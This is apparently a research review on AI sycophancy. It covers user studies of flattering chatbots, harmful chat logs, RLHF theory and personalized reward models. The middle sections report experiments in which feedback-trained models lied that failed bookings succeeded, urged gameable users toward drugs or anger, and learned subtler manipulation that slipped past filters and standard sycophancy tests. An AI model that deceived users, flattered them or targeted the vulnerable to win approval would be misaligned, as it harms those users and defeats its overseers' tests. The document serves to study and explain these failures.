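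### A large minority preferred another assistant

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the comparison with blame in the five studies they report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one study, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Participants then chose the assistant they most wanted to keep talking to.

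Most participants (54.6%) chose the affirming assistant. The reported test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%, so at least about a fifth of participants preferred to be challenged. People who chose the affirming assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say their choice was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

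This evidence can't show whether some people consistently prefer flattery and others criticism, because each person chose only once. The totals would look the same if everyone had a 55% chance of choosing the affirming assistant, with the topic or a lucky phrase deciding each choice. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to see whether people choose the same assistant again with a new problem. The different reasons people gave suggest that they wanted different things from the conversation, though those wants could also change from day to day.

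The main text doesn't break down the choices by personality, so it doesn't show whether self-critical people were more likely to choose the challenging assistant. That assistant was also a poor match for the critics in Swann's self-verification experiments, who confirmed people's low opinions of themselves. It questioned people's reasoning about a situation. A self-critical user who says "this is all my fault" might get a kinder view from an assistant that challenges them.

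Ibrahim and colleagues did test several moderators in a longer study. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of the three assistants or had none. The suggested topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, users of the affirming assistant became somewhat more inclined to consult it instead of friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives at the end (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

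Weak social networks, agreeableness and earlier trust in AI advice each made no significant difference to the main outcomes. The social network result is relevant to the prediction that lonely people will return more, though having few friends is not the same as feeling lonely.

These null results are even weaker evidence than those from the live chats, because the average effects were small. The shift towards consulting the AI was 0.19 standard deviations. If the four groups were about equal in size, a difference that large between the effects on two halves of the sample would have reached significance only about a quarter of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophancy can affect "even the median user", and their averages support that, but they don't rule out much stronger effects on people with few friends.

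### Does agreement make people think more of themselves?

Most of these outcomes concern the chatbot or a dispute. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing how people see themselves. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, sycophantic chatbots increased participants' belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

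*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a divisive political issue, such as gun control or abortion, with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their views. Others talked about cats and dogs, and in the first two experiments a further group talked to a chatbot given no special instructions. Participants rated their political attitudes before and after the conversation.

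The chatbots in these conversations agreed with people's political opinions, which gave people no obvious reason to think of themselves as unusually empathetic. Their self-ratings still rose, which suggests that agreement on one subject can improve a person's general view of themselves. That would make flattery harder to detect, since a chatbot could have this effect without praising anyone.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not find the same change after three weeks. When comparing themselves with the average person, people who had used the affirming assistant rated themselves about as favourably as the neutral group did (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). They rated themselves slightly higher relative to people they knew (0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The lift after a political conversation may fade, or it may depend on feeling that one's side has won. The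 three-week study also compared affirmation with neutrality, while some of the contrast in the political experiments came from chatbots that disagreed with users.

Even if the increase in self-ratings is real, we can't tell from the average whether ratings rose among narcissistic people and people with firmly negative self-views, the two groups whose self-ratings should change least.

In their third political experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested facts and validation separately. They found that one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. So the people who most enjoy a chatbot may not be the ones whose beliefs it changes. Someone who wants approval might return for the warmth without changing their opinions, and someone who cares little for warmth could still accept a selective list of facts.

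People in these experiments also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This supports the suspicion that perceived objectivity, the moderator in Cheng's second experiment, comes partly from the chatbot agreeing with the user.

### More agreement, but no more approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that a more sycophantic assistant doesn't always get better ratings, which suggests that people don't simply like agreement. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one version.

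People rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated views 72% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral, and the most sycophantic version did so 90% of the time.

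The extra agreement may have failed to raise satisfaction for several reasons. Average satisfaction with the ordinary version was already 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. People may also not notice the difference between an agreeable assistant and an overly agreeable one. Or some users could have liked the extra agreement while others found it irritating, so the two reactions cancelled out. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment was unlikely to identify such groups.

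In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. This task resembles the student's essay, and the study measured what people did as well as what they thought. Those who worked with the accurate version lengthened their emails by about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the milder sycophantic version, but an AI grader rated their final emails no better. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, so there may have been little for honest criticism to improve.

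The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so it is unclear what people disliked about the accurate version. Sun and Wang varied the two separately in an experiment described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026). Participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept its opinion or moved towards theirs, and whose tone was either complimentary or neutral.

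People became sceptical when the chatbot both changed its opinion and complimented them, but many considered it more authentic when it changed its opinion without the compliments. This matches the earlier suggestion that an assistant can disguise its sycophancy by seeming to yield to a good argument.

Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their first experiment. Approval increased people's intention to return by 0.83 points in a plain style, but by only about 0.26 points in a chatty, friendly style. The difference between the two increases was not significant after correction.

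An experiment that tested suspicious users only on gushing praise could therefore make them look safer than they are.

### Novices and people who lack confidence

Knowledge of the task might protect people better than any personality trait, but there is little direct evidence. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2026), in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. Bo and colleagues describe the people it misled as novices. This fits the prediction that people who can't judge an answer must rely on the assistant. Researchers would have to give experts the same task and assistant to confirm that lack of knowledge is the reason.

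The experiment most relevant to uncertain users has no results yet. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, of the MIT project on tailoring sycophancy, plan to record how confident people are before they receive an AI's answer and whether they recognize its sycophancy. According to LaMontagne, they will also vary the answer's content separately from its tone. This could show whether unsure people follow an AI because it agrees with them or because it reassures them.

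They measure people's confidence about a particular question, which is different from having a settled view of oneself. A person with high self-esteem can be unsure about a mortgage. But this measure comes closer to testing the prediction about uncertain self-views than any completed experiment does, and it would also test the claim that less confident people benefit from relying more on an agreeable AI.

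### People harmed in real conversations

Experiments on paid volunteers last minutes or weeks and avoid dangerous subjects, so evidence about severe harm has to come from real use. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that conversations with chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some users believed that they had made great discoveries in physics or that the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

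The researchers drew up 28 categories of behaviour and used another language model to label the messages. They checked a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs nearly as well as their labels matched one another's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

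Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages might keep people talking or might result from people's already intense use.

The logs show in detail how a harmful conversation can develop, but they can't be used to identify who is at risk. Most participants came through a support group, publicity about the research, or journalists who had covered such cases. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Without one, a sycophancy rate of 80% doesn't show that these users received more flattery than others, since ordinary users also receive a great deal of it.

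The logs also can't show whether the users were already vulnerable. A chatbot may have encouraged delusions that were already beginning, or contributed to delusions that would not otherwise have developed. Moore and colleagues mention a separate review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. Those patients were already receiving psychiatric care, so the review could not have found harm among people who had never seen a psychiatrist.

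Users' complaints show a milder range of reactions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Many found the flattery irritating rather than harmful, and one wished ChatGPT would "just answer the damn question directly." About 1.4% of the discussion was about something like addiction to the chatbot's validation, and about 0.26% of users worried that it inflated people's opinions of themselves.

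These percentages are not estimates of how many people are affected, because public complaints over-represent users who recognize the flattery. Users who believe it have no reason to complain. The complaints do show that some people dislike overt flattery enough to say so, which an average rise in liking can hide.

Large collections of ordinary conversations avoid some of this selection. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* summarizes research on "disempowerment", roughly the loss of a person's own judgment to a chatbot. The researchers describe the risk in any one conversation as low, but the total harm across a huge number of conversations as considerable.

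A rate per conversation can't show how the harm is distributed among people. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Every user might have one harmful conversation in 1,000, or one user in 1,000 might have nothing but harmful ones. The first case calls for making the assistant safer for everyone, and the second for finding and helping a small group. Researchers can distinguish the two only by linking each person's conversations, which reduces privacy.

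### Susceptibility or heavy use?

People who suffer more harm from chatbots may be more susceptible to flattery, or they may encounter more of it. Suppose 10% of a million users are lonely and have 60 conversations a month, while the others have 10, and every conversation carries the same 1 in 10,000 risk of harm.

| | Lonely users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Conversations per month | 6,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
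| Harmful conversations per month | 600 | 900 |

Lonely users make up 10% of users but account for 40% of the harm. A survey would find a strong link between loneliness and harm, even though a flattering reply affects a lonely person no more than anyone else. Similarly, correlations between problematic chatbot use and traits such as narcissism would not show whether a flattering reply affects people with those traits more than others.

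How people use a chatbot matters as well as how much they use it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations that found sycophancy was most common when people wanted relationship advice, and that users can push an assistant towards validating them. Someone who often asks about quarrels, and objects whenever the assistant sides with the other person, will receive more flattery than someone who asks about spreadsheets. Part of what looks like susceptibility may therefore reflect what people ask and how they respond to the answers.

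Distress may also cause heavy use. Moore and colleagues report a survey in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health, and according to reviews of the field, many such users have existing conditions and limited access to care. People who are already unwell would be over-represented among heavy users even if chatbots had no effect on them.

Random assignment removes this problem by giving everyone the same amount of use. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression. In their own three-week study, participants' emotional well-being did not depend on whether their assistant was affirming, neutral or challenging. This makes it less likely that a few weeks of affirmation cause much of the distress in the surveys, at least for the average volunteer. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night might respond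 differently from a person who completes 12 paid sessions.

But random assignment also removes the choice real users have to stop using an assistant. If self-critical people find a flattering assistant unconvincing and stop using it, they will be missing from the logs, and the remaining users will seem to enjoy flattery more than people in general do. If they keep using it because they hope the next compliment will finally convince them, they will appear satisfied.

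## Does training on user approval teach a model to target the users it can please?

Training on user approval can teach a model to give harmful, flattering replies only to the users who reward them. Researchers have demonstrated this with simulated users whom a model could easily tell apart. The evidence about real people is much weaker, and in records of their choices between replies, they favour agreement only slightly. But even a slight preference can change a model's behaviour, and the change can differ between users if the model has information about them.

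### When preference learning increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which preference learning makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference learning.) The condition uses these quantities:

- x is the prompt, which may include the earlier conversation, and y is a reply to it.
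- A(x, y) equals 1 if the reply agrees with a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 if it corrects that belief.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply.
- p is the probability that the model agrees before preference learning.
- β, a positive number, is the strength of training. A larger β pushes the model harder towards high-scoring replies and lets it move further from its starting point.

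In the idealized form of training that they analyse, the procedure multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) across the agreeing replies that the original model might write, and m₀ the average across its correcting replies. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ is the rescaling factor. As long as the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, everything except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. With gentle training (a small β), this simply means that agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

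If the model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training hardly changes anything. Strong training is less predictable, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can push m₁ above m₀ even if most agreeing replies score badly.

The scores come from people's comparisons. If the usual kind of reward model fits those comparisons exactly, the average difference in score equals the average log-odds that people choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one. The agreeing reply can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose people choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The average log-odds are then slightly negative (−0.09), so gentle training would reduce agreement.

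Shapira and colleagues also suspect that reward models become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts than on ratings from independent raters, because prompt writers may share the mistakes in their prompts. They have not tested this. The possibility matters for consumer chatbots, where the person who clicks thumbs-up usually asked the question.

The researchers did test the main condition on quiz questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidate replies increased, sycophancy rose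 on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others.

This is good evidence that the condition predicts the direction of change. It is weaker evidence of how much today's assistants flatter people, because companies rarely publish their reward models and a quiz question is very different from a request for feedback on an essay.

### What changes when the model can tell users apart

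The formula works for any behaviour, so A can also stand for excessive praise. In the earlier essay example, 65 of 100 raters chose the flattering reply over the fair one. The same total would also result if 75 of those raters belonged to a group in which 80% choose flattery and the other 25 to a group in which 20% do, since 60 + 5 = 65.

Suppose also that the model flatters 30% of the time before preference learning. The table shows how often it flatters afterwards, both with one reward for everyone and with a separate reward for each group.

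| Strength of training (β) | One reward for everyone | Separate reward, group that mostly prefers flattery | Separate reward, group that mostly prefers fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 63% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 96% | 1% |

With separate rewards, strong training turns an 80% preference into almost constant flattery.

A developer doesn't have to create these groups deliberately. The prompt can contain earlier messages or stored notes about the user, and training can link any detail in them to the approval that follows. This is less likely with paid raters, because the model usually has no information about the rater and can learn only what pleases raters on average.

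### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn such distinctions without anyone asking it to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The model replies to simulated users.
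2. Another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rates each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

They call a user "gameable" if harmful replies can win that user's positive feedback. In the first experiments, every user was gameable. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to take drugs or steal and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When the booking system failed, the model told users it had booked their tickets, because they couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it.

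Many people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would not reward such replies, because they would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others in therapy-like conversations. Each user had background notes, like those an assistant might keep in memory, on their job, problem and character. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

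Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while responding appropriately to the rest. In their 2024 preprint, they report that the effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

In one example, a restaurant owner had yelled at his staff and snapped at his wife, and he wanted help with his anger. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the model offered to help him explore the causes. When the same message came with notes saying that he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model called his staff and family "weak and incompetent" and told him to yell more often.

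The word "gullible" is slightly misleading. These simulated users gave positive feedback only when the chatbot endorsed something harmful that they already wanted to do, so they resemble people who want approval more than people who believe whatever they read.

In further experiments, half the users were gameable and the clues varied. In one, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the people who liked red, and learned it faster than when the notes described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. So a developer can't prevent targeting just by deleting psychological traits from an assistant's memory, because any detail correlated with approval could serve as a clue.

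The hardest versions had no notes, and the users' opening messages were identical or only subtly different, so the model had to rely largely on how users responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of conversations with users who did not reward harmful replies.

### How good must the clues be?

Suppose a harmful reply gains one point of approval from a gameable user and loses one point from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, giving it to everyone scores 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user, so training would strongly discourage it. But if a particular user is gameable with probability q, given the information available to the model, the expected score for that user is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 50%.

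It takes strong evidence to raise the probability that a user is gameable from 2% to more than 50%. The odds that a random user is gameable are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A clue multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among gameable users than among others. For the harmful reply to earn more reward on average, the ratio must be above 49. A phrase that half of gameable users write, but only 1% of others do, has a ratio of 50, which raises the probability to 50.5%, just over the threshold.

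The background notes in the 2% experiment were far better clues than this, because the researchers had a language model write a telling trait into each user's notes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a rare group when something clearly marks its members, but not whether it could find 2% of real users from messier information.

In the conversations without notes, 75% of replies to gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of replies to other users. As a rough estimate, if the model replied at the same rates when only 2% of users were gameable, it would score 0.015 − 0.196 = −0.18 points per conversation, and further training would make it more cautious.

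Weak clues can add up, however. If four independent clues are each three times as common among gameable users as among other users, their combined likelihood ratio is 81. Real clues overlap, so a model would need more of them to reach that ratio. A record of which replies a person approved of before might be more informative than any description of their character.

Ordinary flattery requires much weaker evidence that a user is gameable than dangerous advice does, because users who don't want flattery may mind it only a little. In the table, flattering a gameable user still adds one point of approval.

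| Points lost with each other user | Flattery pays if the user is gameable with a probability above | Likelihood ratio needed if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 24.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 0.02 | just under 2% | None, because it pays with everyone |

Training can teach a model to flatter everyone if the users whom flattery doesn't please barely object to it. Targeting earns more approval than flattering everyone when a reply strongly pleases some users and clearly annoys the rest. Gushing praise may divide users this way more than quiet agreement does, since some users complain about gushing but may not notice when an assistant agrees too readily.

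### Remedies and tests that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried solved the problem or was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the filter could stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk people out of booking. For example, it suggested that someone who wanted a weekend pass to a film festival might find the subtitles tiring.

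The filter missed much of this subtler manipulation. It removed most of the harmful examples from the therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful replies in those settings from the borderline conversations that remained. A developer can't assume a model will be safe just because each of its training examples looks acceptable.

Standard tests did not reveal the targeting either. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how a user's stated opinion affects the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures how the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like it or to have written it.

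| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on user feedback | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy conversations, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy conversations, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy conversations, safety examples mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on these tests. The model trained with safety examples scored much better than the original, even though it still behaved harmfully in the therapy conversations. A company that relied on the tests could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

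The test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful replies. A test on a representative sample of users would do only slightly better, because behaviour that affects 2% of users can raise the overall rate by at most two percentage points. Klem and Peters's study of consumer apps opened a new conversation for every prompt, so it could not have detected targeting based on a user's history.

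Reading the model's reasoning might not help much. In the preprint, Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, though it sometimes also expressed a willingness to manipulate them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for any reply that agrees with a false belief, with the penalty chosen so that training doesn't increase agreement. This depends on reliably detecting unwarranted agreement, which is hard when a reply endorses something by leaving out an objection. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the practical version uses one penalty to hold average agreement steady.

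But a steady average can hide targeting. In the essay example with separate rewards and β = 1, a single penalty for flattery could keep the average at 30%. Flattery would still rise to about 39% for the group that mostly prefers it and fall to about 4% for the other group.

### What the experiment implies for deployed assistants

The simulation shows that feedback from a small minority of users can be enough to produce targeted harm. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because a language model played the users and the researchers chose what those users would reward. Some of the settings were also artificial, such as a booking system that always failed.

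The model is old and small by current standards, but harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Today's much more capable systems might be better at recognizing which users are gameable, but they may also have safety training that is harder to undo.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but the cases are few, and those platforms offer companionship, which may itself attract more vulnerable people. The GPT-4o episode shows that a major developer has used thumbs-up data in training, but OpenAI's account describes a change in the model's general behaviour and gives no evidence that the model singled out particular users.

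### How much do people's choices favour agreement?

Training on user approval would carry less risk if people rarely preferred sycophantic replies. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of real human choices to find out whether this is the case. They built an automated grader that separates sycophancy from justified agreement by accounting for whether the user is right.

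The grader is a language model given written rules and examples. It labels each claim the user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on values or religion, or impossible to verify. It also judges how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a mistaken reply could do. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags "inappropriate agreement" if the reply does not challenge a claim that needs correction. The grader would accept praise for the clear opening of the student's essay but would flag a reply that called the claim about shop income convincing.

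The grader agreed with the majority of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 replies, or 92%. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable, so its overall rates of flagged replies are probably somewhat too high. On another 99 replies, it matched expert judgments 92 times.

The three datasets come from different kinds of raters. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, who compare two models. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four replies, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs.

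| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap in agreeableness (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but by a much smaller margin when the agreement was inappropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter by preferring agreement. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training added little sycophancy to three small open models.

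The gaps look small partly because most pairs were tied, with both replies or neither showing inappropriate agreement. When only one reply did, people preferred it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Under the condition Shapira and colleagues derived, even a small bias towards agreement can make a model agree more if training is strong enough.

However, people may have preferred those replies for other reasons, such as clearer writing, and the Meta researchers did not train a model on the choices to see what it would learn. The three language models used as graders also agreed only moderately about which replies were inappropriate (kappa between 0.39 and 0.52), and random grading errors would make a real gap look smaller.

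The averages also combine topics with very different results. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in agreeableness was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Someone who wants a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel may reward agreement much more than someone who asks about history.

### Signs of who will reward agreement

The Meta audit's most relevant result for targeting is that, overall, raters preferred agreeable replies more strongly when the user seemed less open to disagreement. These users sounded defensive, treated the matter as settled or wanted validation.

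| User's claim and openness to disagreement | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claim, low openness | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid claim, high openness | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
| Contested claim, low openness | +19.5 | +18.8 | +6.2 |
| Contested claim, medium openness | +11.7 | +6.0 | +11.6 |

How people write therefore gives some indication of how much they will reward agreement. A model trained on their choices could learn to agree most with users who seem least willing to hear an objection, including some who most need correction. But for contested claims in Community Alignment, raters preferred agreement more when the user was moderately open to disagreement.

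These differences are also far too small to identify a rare group of users as clearly as the notes in the simulation did. Because the audit compares conversations rather than following individuals, it can't distinguish people who usually want validation from people who were upset that day.

### When a language model does the rating

Developers can also have a language model rate replies against written criteria, which is cheaper than asking people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria could increase sycophancy. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to have this effect, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony.

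Another model, whose instructions didn't mention sycophancy, wrote a grading guide for each value. The guide for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position", and the one for social harmony discouraged contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. For comparison, the researchers also used guides that prioritized the opposite of each value.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately with each of the 40 guides. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides that emphasized the chosen values, 36.9% with the opposite guides, and 37.9% with a neutral guide. The gap between the emphasizing and opposite guides grew from 0.3 points after ten steps to 3 points, and was still growing when training ended. When the value was supportiveness, the gap reached 6 points.

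All 20 values changed agreement in the expected direction, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had picked the values because they expected this result. When they tried 20 randomly chosen values, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a developer could increase sycophancy by accident, without any user clicking thumbs-up. It doesn't show how often that happens, and because each guide applied the same criteria to everyone, it did not test targeting.

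Putting a profile of the user before the question had the largest effect in the Meta paper, larger than that of human choices or grading guides.

### A reward model for each user

In the simulation, one model served everyone and had to learn which users were gameable. It would not have to if the developer trained a separate reward model for each person, because each person's own clicks would determine the reward. The likelihood ratio of 49 would then no longer be an obstacle. In the 2024 preprint, Williams and colleagues expected user-specific models to worsen the effects they studied.

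*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a method for building personalized reward models, warns that a reward based on limited and narrow feedback is more likely to misrepresent what the user wants, and that the assistant may then exploit the error. It also warns that such a reward can exaggerate a person's existing preferences.

Chance alone could do some of this. A user who has no preference between flattering and fair replies and compares ten pairs has a 5.5% chance of choosing the flattering reply at least eight times. Among a million such users, about 55,000 would appear to have a strong preference for flattery, and a reward model fitted to each person's ratings alone would reward flattering them. Combining each person's ratings with information from other users would reduce this error, but would also pull its estimates for people with unusual preferences towards the majority.

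Later ratings may not correct the mistake if the user now sees mostly flattering replies. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a system interprets positive feedback as a request for agreement and increasingly reinforces the user's views. It recommends that systems adapt to users' preferences without endorsing their claims, and never treat approval as evidence that an answer is correct.

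Personalized training is also spreading to systems that act for the user. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) applies it to assistants for shopping, travel planning and scheduling, and acknowledges that someone could misuse such a system to increase engagement at the user's expense. A shopping assistant could flatter a customer's taste to make a sale, much like the department store's leaflet, but it would also have a record of which compliments had worked.

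The case for personal rewards is that a shared reward imposes the majority's taste on everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that imposing the majority's taste is also a form of manipulation, and calls the risks of personalization "real but manageable" if users have transparency and control. The essay example partly supports this. With moderate training, a shared reward raised flattery to 44% even for the group that mostly preferred fair replies, while a separate reward cut it to 10%. But with its own reward, the other group received flattery 63% of the time instead of 44%, and that group would include any students who approve of praise that stops them from revising.

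These warnings and reassurances are predictions about personal reward models, not measurements of their effect on flattery. *One Adapts to Any* suggests adding a shared safety model that blocks unsafe replies whatever the user prefers. The filters in the simulation worked similarly and missed much of the subtler manipulation. A safety filter would also be unlikely to block a reply that calls a weak essay superb.

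## Does a stored profile of the user make a model more flattering?

A stored profile usually makes a model agree with its user more, even if the developer never trains the model on that user's feedback. The increase ranges from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, depending on the model and how researchers measure it. There is little evidence so far that models direct the extra flattery at the people most susceptible to it. To target them, a model would have to recognize them from their chats, and current methods identify personality only roughly.

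### A profile that fits the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from 953 personas (invented users with written histories). They designed each message to elicit agreement with one persona about a fact, a moral dispute, the persona's own abilities or work, or the nature of AI. Before the message, the model received a one-paragraph profile of that persona, a profile of a different persona, or no profile. Some versions also included a conversation of 32,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a short book. They used the grader from their study of human choices, which counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim needed correction.

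| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |

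Without any added context, the models agreed inappropriately with roughly 22% of the messages, and a matching profile increased that rate by about a third. The effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Personal conversations raised agreement a little even when they came from a different persona.

All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Their rates of inappropriate agreement differed even more without a profile, ranging from 0.2% to 48%. A user's choice of assistant may therefore matter more than whether it stores a profile.

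It is unclear why the profile had to match. Suppose the student with the essay about cars has a profile that mentions years of campaigning for a car-free town centre. A model might agree with the claim about shop income because the profile suggests that disagreement would upset the student, or that the student is well informed. The agreement would be unwarranted either way, but a developer would need to know the reason to fix it.

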